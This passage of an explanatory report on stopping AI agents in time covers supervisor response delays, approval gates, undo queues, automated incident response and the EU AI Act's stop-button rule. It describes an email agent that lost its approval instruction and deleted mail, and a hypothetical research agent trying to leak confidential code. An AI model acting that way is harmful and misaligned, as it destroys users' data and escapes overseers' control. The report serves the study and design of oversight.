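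Yue's instruction to wait for approval failed for a different reason. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. When the inbox filled that space, the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction. Yue said the same request had worked on a small test inbox she had used for weeks. The size of the real inbox removed the safeguard and put more of her email at risk, much as the network fault in the reactor stopped the cooling and disabled the quench.

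This is one person's account of one incident, so it can't show how often such incidents happen. But Yue's screenshot supports her account, and she had little reason to invent what she called a rookie mistake.

### Why a person who needs a minute is too slow

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent acts once every five seconds and its supervisor typically needs 60 seconds to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and stop the agent. In that time the agent takes 12 more actions. If her response times vary as much as the reactor operator's (σ = 0.4), the slowest 5% of her responses take at least 116 seconds, during which the agent takes at least 23 actions.

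If the first sign of trouble appears one action before an irreversible payment, she has five seconds:

P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(5/60) / 0.4 ) = 1 − Φ(−6.2) ≈ 1

Better training would hardly help. A supervisor who typically responded in ten seconds would still be late 96% of the time.

When an agent does damage in small pieces, such as by deleting emails one after another, each piece has its own point of no return. The supervisor may be too late to save the first twelve emails but in time to save the rest, so the analyst should estimate how much the agent can destroy before the supervisor stops it. The number of actions is only a rough guide to the damage, because a single command can empty an inbox.

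Real agents can be about this fast. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) report that agents writing and running code took about 10 seconds on average to carry out short test tasks, while agents operating a web browser took about 74 seconds. A person who needed a minute to intervene would typically be too late to stop one of these coding tasks.

Supervising several agents makes the delay longer. If a supervisor checks 20 agents in turn for 15 seconds each, every agent goes unwatched for 285 seconds at a time, during which it can take 57 actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI systems interact.

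### Approval before an irreversible step

The designer can make the agent wait for approval before it sends a payment or deletes a file. The point of no return then comes only after the supervisor approves, so taking longer to decide only delays the action. If she does nothing, the money stays in the account, whereas the reactor's operator loses the vessel by doing nothing.

She can still approve a harmful action without noticing what is wrong with it, and this is more likely when she gets many requests. An agent that acts every five seconds takes 720 actions an hour. If she spent a minute on each, she would need 12 hours to check one hour's work. If only one action in a hundred needs approval, each agent sends her about seven requests an hour, and eight agents take up nearly all her time. With 20 agents, she would have 25 seconds for each request.

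The earlier threshold rule can help decide which actions should need approval. Suppose that a minute of her time costs 1 dollar, one request in a thousand is harmful, and she catches 90% of the harmful ones. A check is then worth making if the mistake would cost more than

1 / (0.001 × 0.9) ≈ 1,100 dollars

By this calculation, a $50,000 payment should need approval but a $5 payment should not. The 90% figure is probably optimistic for someone who has just approved hundreds of harmless requests. Gaube and colleagues also warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting an AI system's output quickly.

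Irreversible actions are not always easy to recognize. Xiao and colleagues tested code agents on 25 kinds of risky task and treated the consequences of 18 as impossible to reverse. These included deleting a sensitive file and also reading one, because the agent's user cannot unsee what the agent has revealed.

Approval also has to work even if the agent loses its instructions. Yue had asked for approval before any action, but only in the conversation. If the email account had required a separate confirmation before deleting anything, the inbox would have been safe even after the agent lost that instruction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the need to restrict an agent's privileges outside the language model among the particular challenges of making agents comply with the law.

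A less demanding option is to delay the irreversible step. Software can hold a payment in a queue for ten minutes, or keep deleted files for a month, while the agent continues with other work. A supervisor who took five minutes to reach that agent would still have five minutes to cancel the payment, which would almost always be enough. This works only if she notices, because the payment goes out after ten minutes unless someone cancels it.

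### Stopping halfway through a task

The reactor's specification could list the conditions that make the vessel safe. For an agent, those conditions depend on the task and on how much of it the agent has done. If a supervisor stops an agent after it has paid an invoice but before it has recorded the payment, the company's accounts will still show the invoice as unpaid, and the next agent to work on them may pay it again.

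Returning the agent to an earlier saved state doesn't solve this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring an agent's state doesn't undo its effects on outside systems, and that a restored agent may repeat actions it has already taken, including payments.

Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. Restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again. A supervisor who pauses an agent, as the reactor's operator might hold the feed, may therefore need to correct its plan before letting it resume.

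The same study suggests that there is often evidence a supervisor could notice. In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run, and the visible failure came much later. In many cases a supervisor would therefore have much longer than a few seconds to intervene, provided that someone picked out the evidence from a long log.

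These figures should be treated with caution because a language model did the annotation and the sample contains only failed runs. If similar contradictions are just as common in successful runs, a monitor that flagged every one would produce many false alarms.

It would make sense to give the supervisor two commands. One would stop the agent immediately, and the other would let it finish or undo the current transaction, record what it had done and then wait. Machine designers already make a similar choice between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to rest before cutting it. If the agent is about to send a second payment, the supervisor needs the immediate stop, even though someone will have to clean up afterwards.

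### Letting software respond first

Because people are often too slow, software can respond first. Xiao and colleagues built AIR, which checks for damage after each step that matches one of its rules. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers the check, an incident described in ordinary language, and how to contain and repair it. The agent's own language model judges whether the incident has happened. If so, the agent carries out the repair and ends the task. AIR then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

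No person takes part in this response. The average times, in seconds, were:

| | Code agent | Agent doing household tasks in a simulation | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding that an incident has happened | 6.9 | 8.6 | 11.7 |
| Containing and repairing it | 10.5 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| Both together | 17.4 | 30.8 | 37.7 |
| The agent's own task, for comparison | 10.2 | 20.8 | 74.3 |

AIR detected more than 90% of the incidents. The agent doesn't start another step during the check, so AIR's delays matter much less than a person's would. But AIR checks for damage only after a step has finished, and it can't recover a deleted file without a copy. When Xiao and colleagues had a language model write the rules, some rules required the agent to restore files that no longer existed.

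The checks also made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer, which might lead a company to switch them off. AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. At that rate, a company running a thousand safe tasks a day would face about 35 needless stops.

The agent and the check use the same language model, so one misunderstanding might both cause an incident and hide it. Xiao and colleagues accept that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest passing doubtful cases to a person. That person might still need a minute, but the agent could wait for them.

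### Whether the supervisor can, and may, stop the agent

A working stop control is little use to an overseer who lacks the authority to use it. Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a multidisciplinary seminar in 2025, separate the overseer's capability from the feasibility of the intervention. Capability covers authority, skill, willingness to act, understanding of the situation, and coordination with other overseers. Feasibility covers how often the person must intervene, the effort required, the financial cost, the damage to reputation, the urgency, and the harm a wrong intervention could do.

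Yue understood what was happening and was willing to act, but she had no feasible way to intervene from her phone. An employee with an excellent stop button may be unwilling to use it if her manager punishes delays.

The framework deals with reluctance better than most of the hazard analysis methods described earlier, because it explicitly includes the cost of intervening. But it lists willingness under capability and cost under feasibility, although people are often unwilling because the cost is high. It also gives no way to judge whether a cost is too high or a response too slow, so an analyst would still need the threshold rule and the timing calculation.

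Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Gaube and colleagues did not test whether people who use the template then intervene more successfully.

Conflicts over authority also appear in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), which applies STPA's search for unsafe commands to a research agent inside an AI company. In one scenario, the security team detects the agent trying to send confidential code outside the company but delays shutting it down. Managers want the research finished, and the team lacks the authority to overrule them. The team also believes closer monitoring will be enough, and the decision-makers underestimate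 the harm from a leak compared with the harm from a delay.

This is a withheld intervention, so a faster shutdown control would not help. The company would have to let the security team stop the agent without asking permission, just as the reactor's written rules let any operator quench a batch. Mylius also lists the opposite mistakes, such as shutting the agent down when no code has leaked and keeping it off for too long. He based the scenario on a hypothetical system, so it shows how a shutdown could fail but not how likely that is.

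In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a coding agent in an imaginary AI company, which they based on public documents from real companies. By their definition, a company has lost control of an internal AI system when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt its changes in time to prevent serious harm.

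One unsafe command that Carlucci and colleagues found is an order to stop the agent that comes after it has produced something harmful. The order may come late because the company's decision procedure takes too long or because the warning reaches the oversight team late. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough given how fast an agent acts. At one action every five seconds, the agent would take 360 actions in that time. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after a session ends, so a warning could arrive after the company had already adopted the agent's code.

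The public documents name someone who can expand an agent's deployment but nobody who can pause or restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have someone with that authority without saying so. But an outsider can't check that the authority exists, and an employee who had to find out who has it during an emergency would lose time.

They also describe how safeguards can weaken without any single failure. Staff add exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more and more code without adding reviewers. A new model can change the agent's behaviour overnight while the monitoring still suits the old model. A company should therefore repeat its timing estimates whenever it changes the model, because a faster agent leaves less time to respond.

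Carlucci and colleagues decline to estimate probabilities, partly because no catastrophic loss of control has happened yet, so there is no data for calculating a rate. That is a good reason not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but companies can measure response times and false alarms in ordinary use. The study recommends recording the time from each alert to the intervention and giving the detailed figures to an auditor in confidence.

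### The stop button in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interrupt such a system with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

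Many agents fall outside this rule. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, and so is a finance agent if it assesses people's creditworthiness. They do not class ordinary coding agents as high-risk, and a personal agent that sorts email would probably not qualify either.

The requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, says the delay is meant to allow time for technical standards, guidelines and national authorities. AI in machinery will come under the EU's machinery rules instead, and the commentary *Regulation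 (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* says those rules should include equivalent requirements by August 2028.

Nannini and colleagues report that prEN 18229-1, the standard that covers human oversight, was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not gone out for public comment. The European standards bodies had shortened their procedures to try to finish by the end of 2026. The EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Designers therefore had the wording of Article 14 but no agreed technical explanation of what it means for an agent to halt safely mid-task.

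Article 14 also sets no time limit. A stop button that took three minutes to work could arguably satisfy its wording, though it would have done little to protect Yue's inbox. A functional specification would need a stricter requirement, such as "The agent shall start no new action more than one second after a stop command from any device the supervisor uses, and shall then list the actions it has completed". An engineer could test this by sending the command from a phone while the agent was halfway through a batch of deletions.
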